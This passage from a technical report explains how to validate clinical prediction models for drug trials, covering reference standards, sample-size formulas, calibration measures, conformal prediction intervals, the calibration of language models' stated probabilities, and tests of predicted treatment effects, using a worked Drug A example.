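Errors in the reference standard can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If the same physicians labelled both the development and test data, the model may have learned their mistakes, and repeating them in the test will count as correct. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes models that learned to imitate clinicians, and warns that they may also have learned to overlook delirium, heart failure and depression, which clinicians often miss in older patients. Billing codes are a poor substitute for a clinician's judgement. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders may record too few or too many conditions. Some codes are also for conditions that doctors considered and later ruled out.

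The reference standard must also be separate from the model's inputs. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism-screening models, found public datasets in which a questionnaire score determined the label and the individual answers were the predictors. A model can perform very well on such data by learning to add up the answers.

The usual way to improve a reference standard is to use several experts. If three experts each judge 90% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Real experts do worse because they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The experts should work without seeing the model's output, and the sponsor should report how often they agreed before any discussion. This figure belongs in the summary the FDA asks for of how well the reference method performs. It also helps readers interpret the model's score.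 Two experts who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no cases, again with independent errors, will agree on only 82% of them, so a model that matches one expert 82% of the time may be as good as either.

### How many participants the test needs

Small test sets give unstable estimates of a model's accuracy. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, using a model whose predictions were correct by construction. Among patients whose predicted risk was below 5%, the estimated frequency of the outcome ranged from about 0% to 30% across studies, purely by chance.

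An old rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the number for the model at hand. One of their calculations concerns the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), which is the number of reactions that happened divided by the number the model predicted. If a proportion *p* of *n* participants react, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

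SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − *p*) / (*np*)), which gives *n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × SE²).

For Drug A, *p* is 0.05. With a target standard error of 0.1, *n* = 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.01) = 1,900 participants, about 95 of whom will react. If the observed and predicted totals matched exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.82 to 1.22, so when the model predicts an average risk of 5%, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 4.1% to 6.1%. If only 1% of participants reacted, the same precision would require 9,900 participants, although the number of reactions, 99, would hardly change.

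A sample that is large enough for one measure can be too small for another. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, provide formulas for several more. For sensitivity, the share of reactors whom the model rates high risk, the number is

*n* = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × *p*).

Riley and colleagues suggest a confidence interval no wider than 0.1, which means a standard error of about 0.0255. If the sponsor expects a sensitivity of 90%, it needs 2,766 participants, not 1,900. The sponsor should calculate the sample size needed for every measure that matters and use the largest. In Riley and colleagues' example, a model of deterioration in covid-19 patients, the largest was 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome, far more than the rule of thumb requires.

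These formulas need guesses about the results, such as the expected sensitivity, and a wrong guess gives a wrong sample size. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) accounts for uncertainty in these guesses. For the same covid-19 model, this raised the required sample size by about 12%.

All of this concerns precision. A pass mark can demand more, which is why the Drug A plan calls for 4,000 participants.

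### Drug A in numbers

Suppose the sponsor tests an early version of the model on data from a separate trial with 2,000 participants, of whom 100 reacted. The model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, meaning it rates 80% of the non-reactors as low risk.

| | Reacted | Did not react | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, stays in hospital | 90 | 380 | 470 |
| Low risk, goes home | 10 | 1,520 | 1,530 |
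| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The model would send 1,530 people home, of whom 10 (0.65%) would react. That percentage is low partly because the reaction is uncommon. Sending everybody home without any model would give a figure of only 5%. The 10 misses are also 10% of all reactors, twice what the plan allows. With 100 reactors in the test, the plan's rule permits only one miss, so this version fails.

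Overall accuracy, the share of participants the model classifies correctly, would be even more misleading. The model gets 1,610 of 2,000 right, or 80.5%. A program that labelled everyone low risk would get 95% right but miss every reaction.

The predictive values describe what a rating means for the person who receives it. The positive predictive value is the share of participants rated high-risk who react, and the negative predictive value is the share of those rated low-risk who don't. Both depend on how common the reaction is. The last column of the next table shows this for a population where only 1% react, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

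| Measure | Calculation | Result (95% confidence interval) | If 1% react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90 / 100 | 90% (83–94%) | 90% |
| Specificity | 1,520 / 1,900 | 80% (78–82%) | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 90 / 470 | 19% (16–23%) | 4% |
| Negative predictive value | 1,520 / 1,530 | 99.35% (98.8–99.6%) | 99.87% |

At a prevalence of 1%, only 20 of 2,000 participants react, and the model identifies 18 of them. It also wrongly rates 20% of the 1,980 non-reactors, or 396 people, as high risk, so its positive predictive value is 18 / 414, or about 4%. The hospital would keep 23 people overnight for each reactor identified, compared with about five at the higher prevalence.

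The same arithmetic can make a model look much better than it is. If a sponsor saved money by testing the model on 100 reactors and only 100 non-reactors, the positive predictive value would be 90 / 110, or 82%, far higher than in the new trial. Predictive values are meaningful only when the test data have the same reaction rate as the population in which the model will be used, or when the sponsor recalculates them for that rate. Recalculating still assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not if the new population has, for example, milder reactions.

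The confidence intervals are part of the result. Even the top of the interval for sensitivity, 94%, is below the 95% that the plan requires, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure. This interval is also much wider than the one for specificity, because sensitivity is estimated from 100 reactors and specificity from 1,900 non-reactors.

So far the model has only sorted people into two groups, but if it gives each participant a risk, the sponsor can move the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more reactors but also keeps more people in hospital unnecessarily. The area under the ROC curve summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen reactor a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-reactor. With 100 reactors and 1,900 non-reactors, there are 190,000 such pairs. If the model ranked 93% of them correctly, the area would be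 0.93, and the standard-error formula that Whittle and colleagues use would give an interval of about 0.90 to 0.96.

The area under the ROC curve is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a cut-off. But the trial will use only one cut-off, and ranking patients well elsewhere on the scale doesn't protect participants. Models with similar areas also aren't necessarily interchangeable. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* gives the example of deep vein thrombosis, where models with similar overall performance gave very different predictions for the same individuals.

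### Measures for other outputs

When a model estimates a continuous endpoint, such as tumour diameter, rather than a class or a risk, the simplest measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's value and the reference value. Reports should also give the average signed error, which shows whether the model's values tend to be too high or too low. If one model measures every tumour 4 mm too large, and another measures half of them 4 mm too large and half 4 mm too small, both have a mean absolute error of 4 mm. The average signed error is 4 mm for the first model and zero for the second, so only the first is biased.

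Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variation between patients that the model accounts for. It can make a model seem more accurate than it is. Riley and colleagues discuss a model that predicts back pain intensity on a scale from 0 to 100, with an R² of 0.40. Pain scores in the study had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the model is well calibrated, its errors still have a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is a lot if a drug is supposed to reduce pain by 10 points. R² also falls when patients are more alike, even if the errors stay the same size, so values from different trials are hard to compare.

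The 0.40 came from only 53 people, and its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 0.60. The number of participants for a precise estimate is

*n* = 4R²(1 − R²)² / SE².

With an R² of 0.40 and a confidence interval 0.1 wide, Riley and colleagues arrive at 886 participants.

Ordinal scores, such as a grade from 0 to 4 for inflammation in a biopsy, call for a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Suppose that a pathologist and a model each give grade 0 to 90% of biopsies and grade 1 to the rest. They would agree on 82% even if the model assigned its grades at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

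κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17, which is poor. When there are more than two grades, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, an error of three grades counts nine times as much as an error of one. The sponsor should choose the weights in advance, since they can change the result considerably.

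Models that extract facts from text are scored item by item. If experts find 200 adverse events in a set of clinic notes, and a model lists 210, of which 180 are correct, its precision, the share of listed items that are correct, is 180 / 210, or 86%. Its recall, the share of true items that it found, is 180 / 200, or 90%. Specificity can't be calculated here, because nobody can count the events that the notes don't mention. Engineers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.88. F1 can be a bad summary of safety data, because it gives the same weight to a missed heart attack and a spurious headache.

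The team must also decide beforehand what counts as a match. If the model finds the right event but gives the wrong date, the result counts as correct under a lenient rule but not under a strict one. The lenient rule may be fine for a list of side effects, but not for deciding whether an event came before or after the first dose.

When calculating confidence intervals, the sponsor needs to account for extracted items and repeated scans that come from the same participant. Thirty events from one participant's notes are not thirty independent tests, because the model may misread the same doctor's abbreviations every time. A standard remedy is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws participants at random, with replacement, from the test data, keeps each participant's items together, and recalculates the measure. The analyst repeats this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the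 results form the 95% confidence interval.

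## Whether predicted probabilities match what happens

So far the Drug A model has only had to sort participants into high and low risk. If a physician sees its risk estimate, or the trial's rule refers to a percentage, the estimate itself has to be accurate. If the model is well calibrated, about 10% of the participants it gives a 10% risk will react. Calibration is a property of groups, so nobody can judge it from a single participant, who either reacts or doesn't.

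Suppose the model's predicted risks average 2.5% in the test on 2,000 participants. Adding up everyone's risk gives 50 expected reactions, but 100 participants react.

| Predicted risk | Participants | Average prediction | Reactions expected | Reactions observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% to 1% | 530 | 0.75% | 4 | 8 | 1.5% |
| 1% to 10% | 300 | 5% | 15 | 30 | 10% |
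| Above 10% | 170 | 17.6% | 30 | 60 | 35% |
| All | 2,000 | 2.5% | 50 | 100 | 5% |

The ranking is good, since the reaction rate rises steeply from row to row, but every predicted risk is about half what it should be. The area under the ROC curve, 0.93 in this test, is unaffected by this error because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Doubling every risk would correct the whole table and leave the area at 0.93. A model that gave a 2% risk to everyone who went on to react and 1% to everyone else would have a perfect area, even though all the people it rated at 2% would react.

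*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the area under the ROC curve, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

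If the trial of Drug A sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 1%, the 1,530 people in the first two rows of the table go home. The sponsor expects 5 reactions among them, but 10 occur. These are the 10 misses that made the model fail its test. The 530 people in the second row have a true risk of about 1.5%, so correct predictions would have kept them in hospital. The rule would then have sent home 1,000 people, just enough to satisfy the plan, of whom 2 reacted. Better calibration would therefore have prevented most of the misses, but this version would still have failed, because the plan permits only 1 miss with 100 reactors.

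Errors of this size occur in models that doctors use. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. The areas under the curve were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% risk threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. A sponsor who compared only the areas would choose NICE Framingham, the worse model.

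### Four levels of calibration

In the same article, Van Calster and colleagues set out four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the overall rate of the outcome. The usual measure is the ratio of observed to expected events, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and above 1 for a model that underestimates risk. For Drug A, the ratio is 100 / 50, or 2.0. The standard error of its logarithm, from the sample-size formula, is √(0.95 / 100) = 0.097, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.65 to 2.42. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference from 1. The ratio was 1.23 for ADNEX, which was tested on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

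A mismatch between the average predicted risk and the observed rate often has a simple cause. If the developers trained the Drug A model on a trial that used a lower dose, fewer participants would have reacted, and the model would have learned that lower rate. A useless model can also pass this first check. One that gave all 2,000 participants the same 5% risk would have a ratio of exactly 1.

Weak calibration adds a requirement about spread. The predictions should be neither too extreme (too close to 0% and 100%) nor too timid (too close to the average). To check this, statisticians convert each predicted risk *p* to its log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and fit a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on that one number:

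logit(probability of the outcome) = α + β × logit(*p*).

The fitted β is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The calibration intercept is the value of α when the analyst refits the equation with β held at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk.

If everyone in a row of the table had that row's average risk, the intercept for Drug A would be about 0.83, meaning the true odds of a reaction are about 2.3 times the predicted odds. The slope would be about 1.07, so the predictions are spread about right. They are all too low, but this is fairly easy to correct.

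A low slope is a common sign of overfitting, in which a model has learned accidental features of its development data. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients from 18 centres in Europe and America. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63. Leaving the intercept aside, a slope of 0.63 means that a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 80%, and a predicted 10% to an actual 20%. The model also overestimated risk on average, which a sponsor couldn't have guessed from the disease rates, because the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the development data (31%).

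When most people ask whether a predicted risk is right, they are asking about moderate calibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* expresses this as P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *r*) = *r* for every *r*, which means that among patients with predicted risk *r*, the proportion who have the outcome is *r*.

A graph can show whether predicted probabilities match what happens, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion on the vertical. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. The older method divides patients into 5 or 10 groups by predicted risk and plots one point for each, but the graph's shape then depends on where the groups begin and end. A smoothed curve avoids this. At each predicted risk, a method such as loess estimates the observed rate from patients with similar predictions, giving the most weight to the closest.

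The calibration curve can reveal errors that the slope and intercept average out, and it shows where on the scale they occur. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model for patients with iron deficiency anaemia. Predictions up to about 17% were accurate, but a predicted 30% corresponded to an observed rate of about 20%. The error did little harm, because 92% of patients had predictions in the accurate range and the rest would have counted as very high-risk either way. For Drug A, the relevant part of the curve is around 1%, where the rule determines who goes home.

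The low-risk end of the calibration curve is also hard to estimate, because few people with such low risks react. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a precise curve. The early test of Drug A, in which 100 people reacted, falls short of this minimum, and the planned test on 4,000 participants would just reach it. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope when there is less data.

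Many studies use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead, which compares expected and observed counts across groups and returns a p-value. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it in both articles. The p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error, and models tend to pass in small studies. If the Drug A test had only 100 participants, with 5 reactions against 2.5 expected, the error would still be twofold, but 5 or more reactions would occur about one time in ten even if the model were well calibrated. In a very large study, a model can fail because of an error too small to matter.

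Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of the model's inputs. Suppose that a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 200 participants and that 20 of them react, which matches the prediction overall. If 16 of those 20 were among the 100 participants with mildly reduced kidney function, the model underestimates the risk for that half, where it is 16%, and overestimates it for the other half, where it is 4%.

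The statisticians who defined the four levels write in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection of conference abstracts, that strong calibration "occurs only in utopia". No dataset has enough patients of every kind to check it. Sponsors can draw separate calibration curves for a few subgroups chosen in advance, as Van Calster and colleagues did for ADNEX by menopausal status. If the kidneys clear Drug A, kidney function would be an obvious way to define its subgroups.

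### The Brier score and the expected calibration error

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, where *y* is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The score is "proper", meaning that on average no forecast scores lower than the true probability. If a participant's true risk is 5%, a forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475, while forecasts of 0% and 10% both have an expected score of 0.05.

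The Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. A model that gave everyone in the Drug A test a 5% risk would score 0.0475, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for everyone always scores. The scaled Brier score provides a more useful comparison, with a constant forecast like the 5% one. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the constant forecast's score. With the predictions in the table, the Drug A model scores about 0.041, or 14% better than the constant forecast. If every risk were doubled to correct the model's twofold error, it would score about 0.038, or 20% better. The error therefore changes the raw score by only 0.003. For rare outcomes, a sponsor who reports only a Brier score can unintentionally hide a serious calibration problem.

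The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The analyst divides patients into groups, often called bins, by predicted risk and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

ECE = Σ (share of patients in the bin) × |average predicted risk in the bin − observed rate in the bin|.

For the Drug A table, the result is 0.025. The choice of bins doesn't affect it, because the model underestimates risk throughout and the gaps add up. The choice matters a great deal when a model overestimates some risks and underestimates others. Suppose a revised model gives 1,000 participants a 2% risk and the other 1,000 an 8% risk, and that 40 (4%) of the first group and 60 (6%) of the second react.

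| Choice of bins | What the bins contain | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) | All 2,000 in the first bin: predicted 5%, observed 5% | 0 |
| Two of equal size | 1,000 at 2% (observed 4%); 1,000 at 8% (observed 6%) | 0.02 |

Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, but they work poorly for rare outcomes because nearly everyone lands in the first bin. Very small bins hold so few people that chance inflates the ECE. If all 2,000 participants had a true risk near 5% and the model predicted it perfectly, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.012 with 10 bins of 200 people, and about 0.036 with 100 bins of 20. The sponsor should therefore specify the bins in the plan. It should also judge the ECE relative to the predicted risks, since 0.02 is small when predictions average 50% and large when they average 5%.

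A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), a forecast that ignored the patient and always used the frequencies in the development data had an ECE of 0.009. ECE and the Brier score can also rank models differently. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. The hierarchical model had a better Brier score than a simple logistic regression (0.141 against 0.191) but a worse ECE (0.118 against 0.099). The confidence intervals for the ECE overlap widely, so the difference in ECE may be due to chance. The hierarchical model's calibration slope of 2.69 is more informative, because it shows that the predictions were not nearly extreme enough.

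Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals over any single number, because a single number doesn't show the direction of the error or where it occurs. For Drug A, the sponsor could report the observed-to-expected ratio and a smoothed curve, and decide in advance how much error to allow near the 1% threshold.

### When ranking is enough

Some uses of a model depend only on the order of its predictions. If a safety committee has time to read 50 participants' records a week and starts with those at highest predicted risk, halving every predicted risk doesn't change which records it reads. A uniform scaling error also doesn't matter when statisticians enter a prognostic score as a covariate in a linear regression. The regression estimates its own multiplier for the score, so the adjustment is the same even if every score is twice too large.

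Calibration is also not essential in the original Drug A design if the sponsor treats the output as a score, fixes a cut-off on development data, and then counts the missed reactors in the test data. That count is direct evidence about the decision, whether the cut-off corresponds to a true risk of 1% or 2%. Calibration is essential when someone reads the number as a risk, as the physician does in the advisory version, or when an ethics board sets the threshold as a percentage.

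*TwinWeaver* (Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin for cancer patients, developed by researchers at Roche and several universities on the records of 93,054 people. It forecasts blood values and predicts events such as death and disease progression. The event predictions are meant mainly for ranking patients by risk. On two unseen clinical trials, a version fine-tuned on other trials reached an average concordance index of 0.672 for survival and disease progression, against 0.648 for the best competitor. The concordance index is a counterpart of the area under the curve for outcomes that occur over time. Makarov and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version doesn't prevent its event probabilities from falling over time, so it could give a patient a lower chance of having died by month 12 than by month 6. Such scores may still rank patients by risk, but they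 can't serve as survival probabilities in a simulated control arm without more work. An extension of the method does prevent the probabilities from falling over time.

Calibration matters even for ranking when patients come from different sites. If the model's predicted risks are correct at one hospital and half the true value at another, a combined list will rank the second hospital's patients too low.

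### Intervals around continuous predictions

Many models in trials predict a quantity, such as a tumour's diameter in eight weeks. For these models, the counterpart of a calibrated probability is a prediction interval with the right coverage. If a sponsor reports 90% prediction intervals, about 90% of patients' actual values should fall inside them. A prediction interval is much wider than a confidence interval for the average patient, so mistaking a confidence interval for a prediction interval makes a model seem far more certain about individuals than it is.

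To test coverage, an analyst counts how many values in the test data fall inside their predicted intervals. If 180 of 200 patients are covered, the observed coverage is 90%, but the true coverage could be anywhere from about 85% to 93%. The report should also give the intervals' width, because an interval from 0 to 200 mm would cover nearly every tumour but be too wide to be useful.

Conformal prediction builds intervals with guaranteed average coverage around the predictions of any model, however complicated.

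1. Set aside some patients who played no part in training the model, for example 99.
2. Calculate the model's absolute error for each of them.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. In general, for *n* patients and a coverage of 1 − α, take the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new patient, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 6 mm and the model predicts 31 mm for a new patient, the interval is 25 to 37 mm. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the other 99, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case the interval contains the true value.

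The condition that nothing sets the new patient apart is called exchangeability, and it means that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally probable. It is weaker than the assumptions behind many statistical intervals, since the errors need not follow a bell curve and the model need not be accurate. But trials can easily violate it. The 99 patients may come from an earlier trial that used older scanners or enrolled people with less advanced disease. If they all took a placebo, the guarantee doesn't extend to patients on the new drug. Several scans from one patient also aren't exchangeable with scans from different patients, because their errors tend to be similar.

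The guaranteed coverage is also an average over many hypothetical sets of 99 patients. With any one set, the true coverage could easily be 85% or 95%. A larger set narrows that range.

Coverage can be correct on average but poor in a subgroup, just as a model can have moderate calibration and still give wrong risks. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have compact tumours and 200 have irregular ones, which are harder to measure.

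| Patients | Number | Inside their 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact tumours | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Irregular tumours | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The procedure meets its coverage guarantee across all patients, but nearly a third of patients with irregular tumours have values outside their intervals. If irregular tumours are also the most dangerous, the intervals are least reliable for the patients whose doctors most need them. The sponsor can run the procedure separately for each group, which makes the intervals wider for irregular tumours and narrower for compact ones. Each group then needs enough patients of its own, because a 90% conformal interval based on fewer than nine patients is infinitely wide. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every kind of patient without further assumptions, so the sponsor has to decide which groups matter.

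The digital twin model that Makarov and colleagues describe generates several possible courses for each patient's blood values and averages them into one forecast. A sponsor could use the spread of those courses as a prediction interval, but would have to check how often the observed values fall within it, as with any other prediction interval.

### What the FDA asks for and what studies report

The example measures in the FDA's draft do not include the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration slope or the Brier score. The draft uses "calibration" only to mean adjusting a model's output, so a sponsor could fully answer its question about calibration by describing the adjustment, without showing that the adjusted risks match observed event rates.

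The missing evidence would fit under the draft's general request to describe how well predictions agree with observed data. The draft also asks sponsors to specify how they estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and interval coverage would fit there. The agency suggests repeatability and reproducibility studies for estimating this uncertainty. These can show that a model gives the same participant the same risk each time, but the Drug A model could do that and still be wrong by half.

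The predictive values on the FDA's list would partly reveal poor calibration if they were compared with average predicted risk. In the Drug A test, 19% of participants rated high-risk reacted, but their average predicted risk was about 10% (45 / 470). Comparing the two is a crude calibration check with a single bin, but the draft's list doesn't include average predicted risk. A sponsor whose model predicts risk would do well to supply a full calibration curve anyway. The framework from van der Schaar and colleagues names calibration but suggests no measure of it.

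In published research, reporting varies widely between fields.

| Review | Studies | Calibration reporting |
|---|---|---|
| AI for chronic kidney disease | 169 | 12 assessed it |
| AI for sepsis after abdominal surgery | 45 | 9 analysed it explicitly; 3 more gave some information |
| Catheter complications in children | 15 | 8 used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test; 7 drew curves |
| Malnutrition in cancer patients | 13 | 12 assessed it |

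The low rate of calibration assessment for kidney disease models, reported in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, is partly because many of the models classified patients who already had the disease. The studies that did assess calibration were mostly those that predicted future events. This explanation is weaker for the sepsis models in *Before Sepsis Strikes*, which all predict a future complication. *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children* reports that some studies judged calibration acceptable from the Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value alone. The malnutrition models reviewed in *Risk prediction models for malnutrition in cancer patients* show that near-universal reporting of calibration is possible, and 11 of the 13 studies included a calibration curve.

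Research on predicting the outcomes of trials themselves has a worse record of reporting calibration. Fezzi knew of no earlier study in that field that reported a Brier score or a calibration curve. The papers that introduced HINT, a prediction model, and TrialBench, a collection of 23 datasets, report only measures of ranking and classification.

### The stated confidence of language models

When a user asks a language model for a probability, the model generates the number as text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the event happens. Fezzi's study measured how well the two matched for four models, using 675 Phase III cancer trials, of which 75.4% ran to completion. The figures below are for prompts that left out the enrolment field, which reveals the outcome.

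| Forecaster | Area under the curve | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.113 | 0.097 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.83 | 0.150 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.72 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Constant forecast of 75.4% | 0.50 | 0.185 | 0 |

DeepSeek ranked the trials fairly well, but its probabilities were worse than the constant forecast. It answered 0 or 100 for 85% of trials, and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Claude had the best Brier score because it ranked the trials so well, while GPT-5.5 had the lowest calibration error of the four. Given the full record, all four were too pessimistic on average, with mean forecasts between 66% and 71%. The models may have memorized many of these trials from their training data, so their probabilities for new trials could be less reliable.

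In clinical tasks too, the model that chooses best may not give the best probabilities. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* tested five models on choosing the right action for a patient. GPT Sol chose best, with an F1 score of 0.56 averaged over the possible actions, and Jev came fourth with 0.46. But Jev had the best Brier score, 0.610 (lower is better). Treating all actions as equally likely would score 0.750. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than that, at 0.793, although the difference could be due to chance.

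Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the model and the task. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested openly available models on questions about medical images, every model was overconfident on all three benchmarks, and larger models were no better. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were systematically underconfident when judging scientific evidence, a task that isn't specifically clinical. Their Brier scores were worse than if they had answered 50% every time, though they could tell stronger evidence from weaker better than chance. A sponsor therefore can't apply a standard discount to a language model's confidence and has to measure calibration on its own task, with the model version and prompt used in the trial.

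In some settings, a model's stated confidence is so weakly related to whether its answers are right that adjusting it can't help much. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tried to improve the stated confidence of two small models that answer questions about medical images. On questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, it still couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The precision of the answer also matters for rare events. Fezzi asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, which is precise enough when three in four trials finish. But a language model that answered in whole percentages couldn't be used to apply Drug A's 1% rule, because an answer of 1 could mean a risk of 0.6%, which is low enough for the patient to go home, or 1.4%, which isn't.

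## Validating predictions of treatment effect

A reaction to Drug A either happens or doesn't, so a sponsor can compare each prediction with the outcome. This doesn't work for a model that predicts how much a drug will help. Suppose Drug A is meant to keep patients with a chronic illness out of hospital, and the sponsor builds a second model to predict how much it lowers each patient's risk of admission within a year. In a placebo-controlled trial, the model predicts a reduction of 20 percentage points for both Maria and Tom.

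| Participant | Treatment received | Admitted on Drug A? | Admitted on placebo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Drug A | No | Unknown |
| Tom | Placebo | Unknown | Yes |

Suppose Maria takes Drug A and stays well, while Tom takes placebo and goes into hospital. The drug seems to have worked, but Maria might have stayed well on placebo, and Tom might have gone into hospital on Drug A too. The treatment effect for each of them is the difference between their outcomes on Drug A and on placebo, only one of which is observed, so the error in a predicted individual effect can't be calculated directly. In a cross-over trial, participants take both treatments in turn, but this reveals individual effects only under strong assumptions, for instance that the illness returns to the same state between treatments.

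A trial can instead estimate the conditional treatment effect:

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*],

where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are a patient's outcomes with and without the drug, and *X* is the set of characteristics the model uses. Developers often call this an "individualised" effect, but it is an average over everyone with those characteristics. A 10-point reduction could mean that the drug keeps 10 patients in 100 out of hospital and harms nobody, or that it keeps 30 out and puts 20 in. A trial that gives each participant one treatment would have the same result either way.

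### The assumptions behind a causal model

*Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions that let a model estimate τ(*x*) from observed outcomes. The main three, exchangeability, positivity and consistency, also appear in the revised nine-part framework.

Exchangeability here means that treated and untreated patients are comparable, whereas in conformal prediction it concerns the order of patients. Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they can become less comparable later if, for example, the sickest people on placebo drop out. Exchangeability is much harder to defend in health records, because doctors choose who gets a drug, partly for reasons they don't write down.

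Randomisation also ensures positivity, but only for people eligible for the trial. If the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease, the model's predictions for them are extrapolations.

Randomisation doesn't guarantee consistency. If nurses phoned participants every week to remind them to take their tablets, the trial measured the effect of tablets plus phone calls, which may not be the treatment the prediction refers to. Analysts usually also assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, an assumption that can fail for vaccines.

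If all of this holds, τ(*x*) equals the average outcome among treated patients with characteristics *x* minus the average among untreated ones. A model that predicts both averages therefore also predicts the effect, but accurate outcome predictions don't guarantee an accurate effect prediction. Hoogland and colleagues fitted three models to a trial of alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, in 3,035 stroke patients. The models predicted outcomes about equally well, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.83, and their predicted risks correlated above 0.97, but their predicted effects were very different. One model assumed the same effect on the log-odds scale for everyone. Another let the effect vary, and its predictions for the middle 95% of patients ranged from a fall of 16 percentage points in the risk of death or dependency to a rise of 12.

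### Tests on randomised data

The treatment effect in an individual cannot be observed, but a randomised trial can estimate the average effect in any group defined by baseline data. The most direct test of the predictions is to rank participants by predicted benefit, divide them into groups, and compare the two arms within each group. Suppose the sponsor does this in a new trial of 4,000 people, using four groups with 500 people per arm in each.

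| Quarter by predicted benefit | Predicted reduction | Admitted on placebo | Admitted on Drug A | Observed reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 12 points | 30% | 22% | 8 points (2.6 to 13.4) |
| Second | 8 points | 25% | 18% | 7 points (1.9 to 12.1) |
| Third | 4 points | 20% | 15% | 5 points (0.3 to 9.7) |
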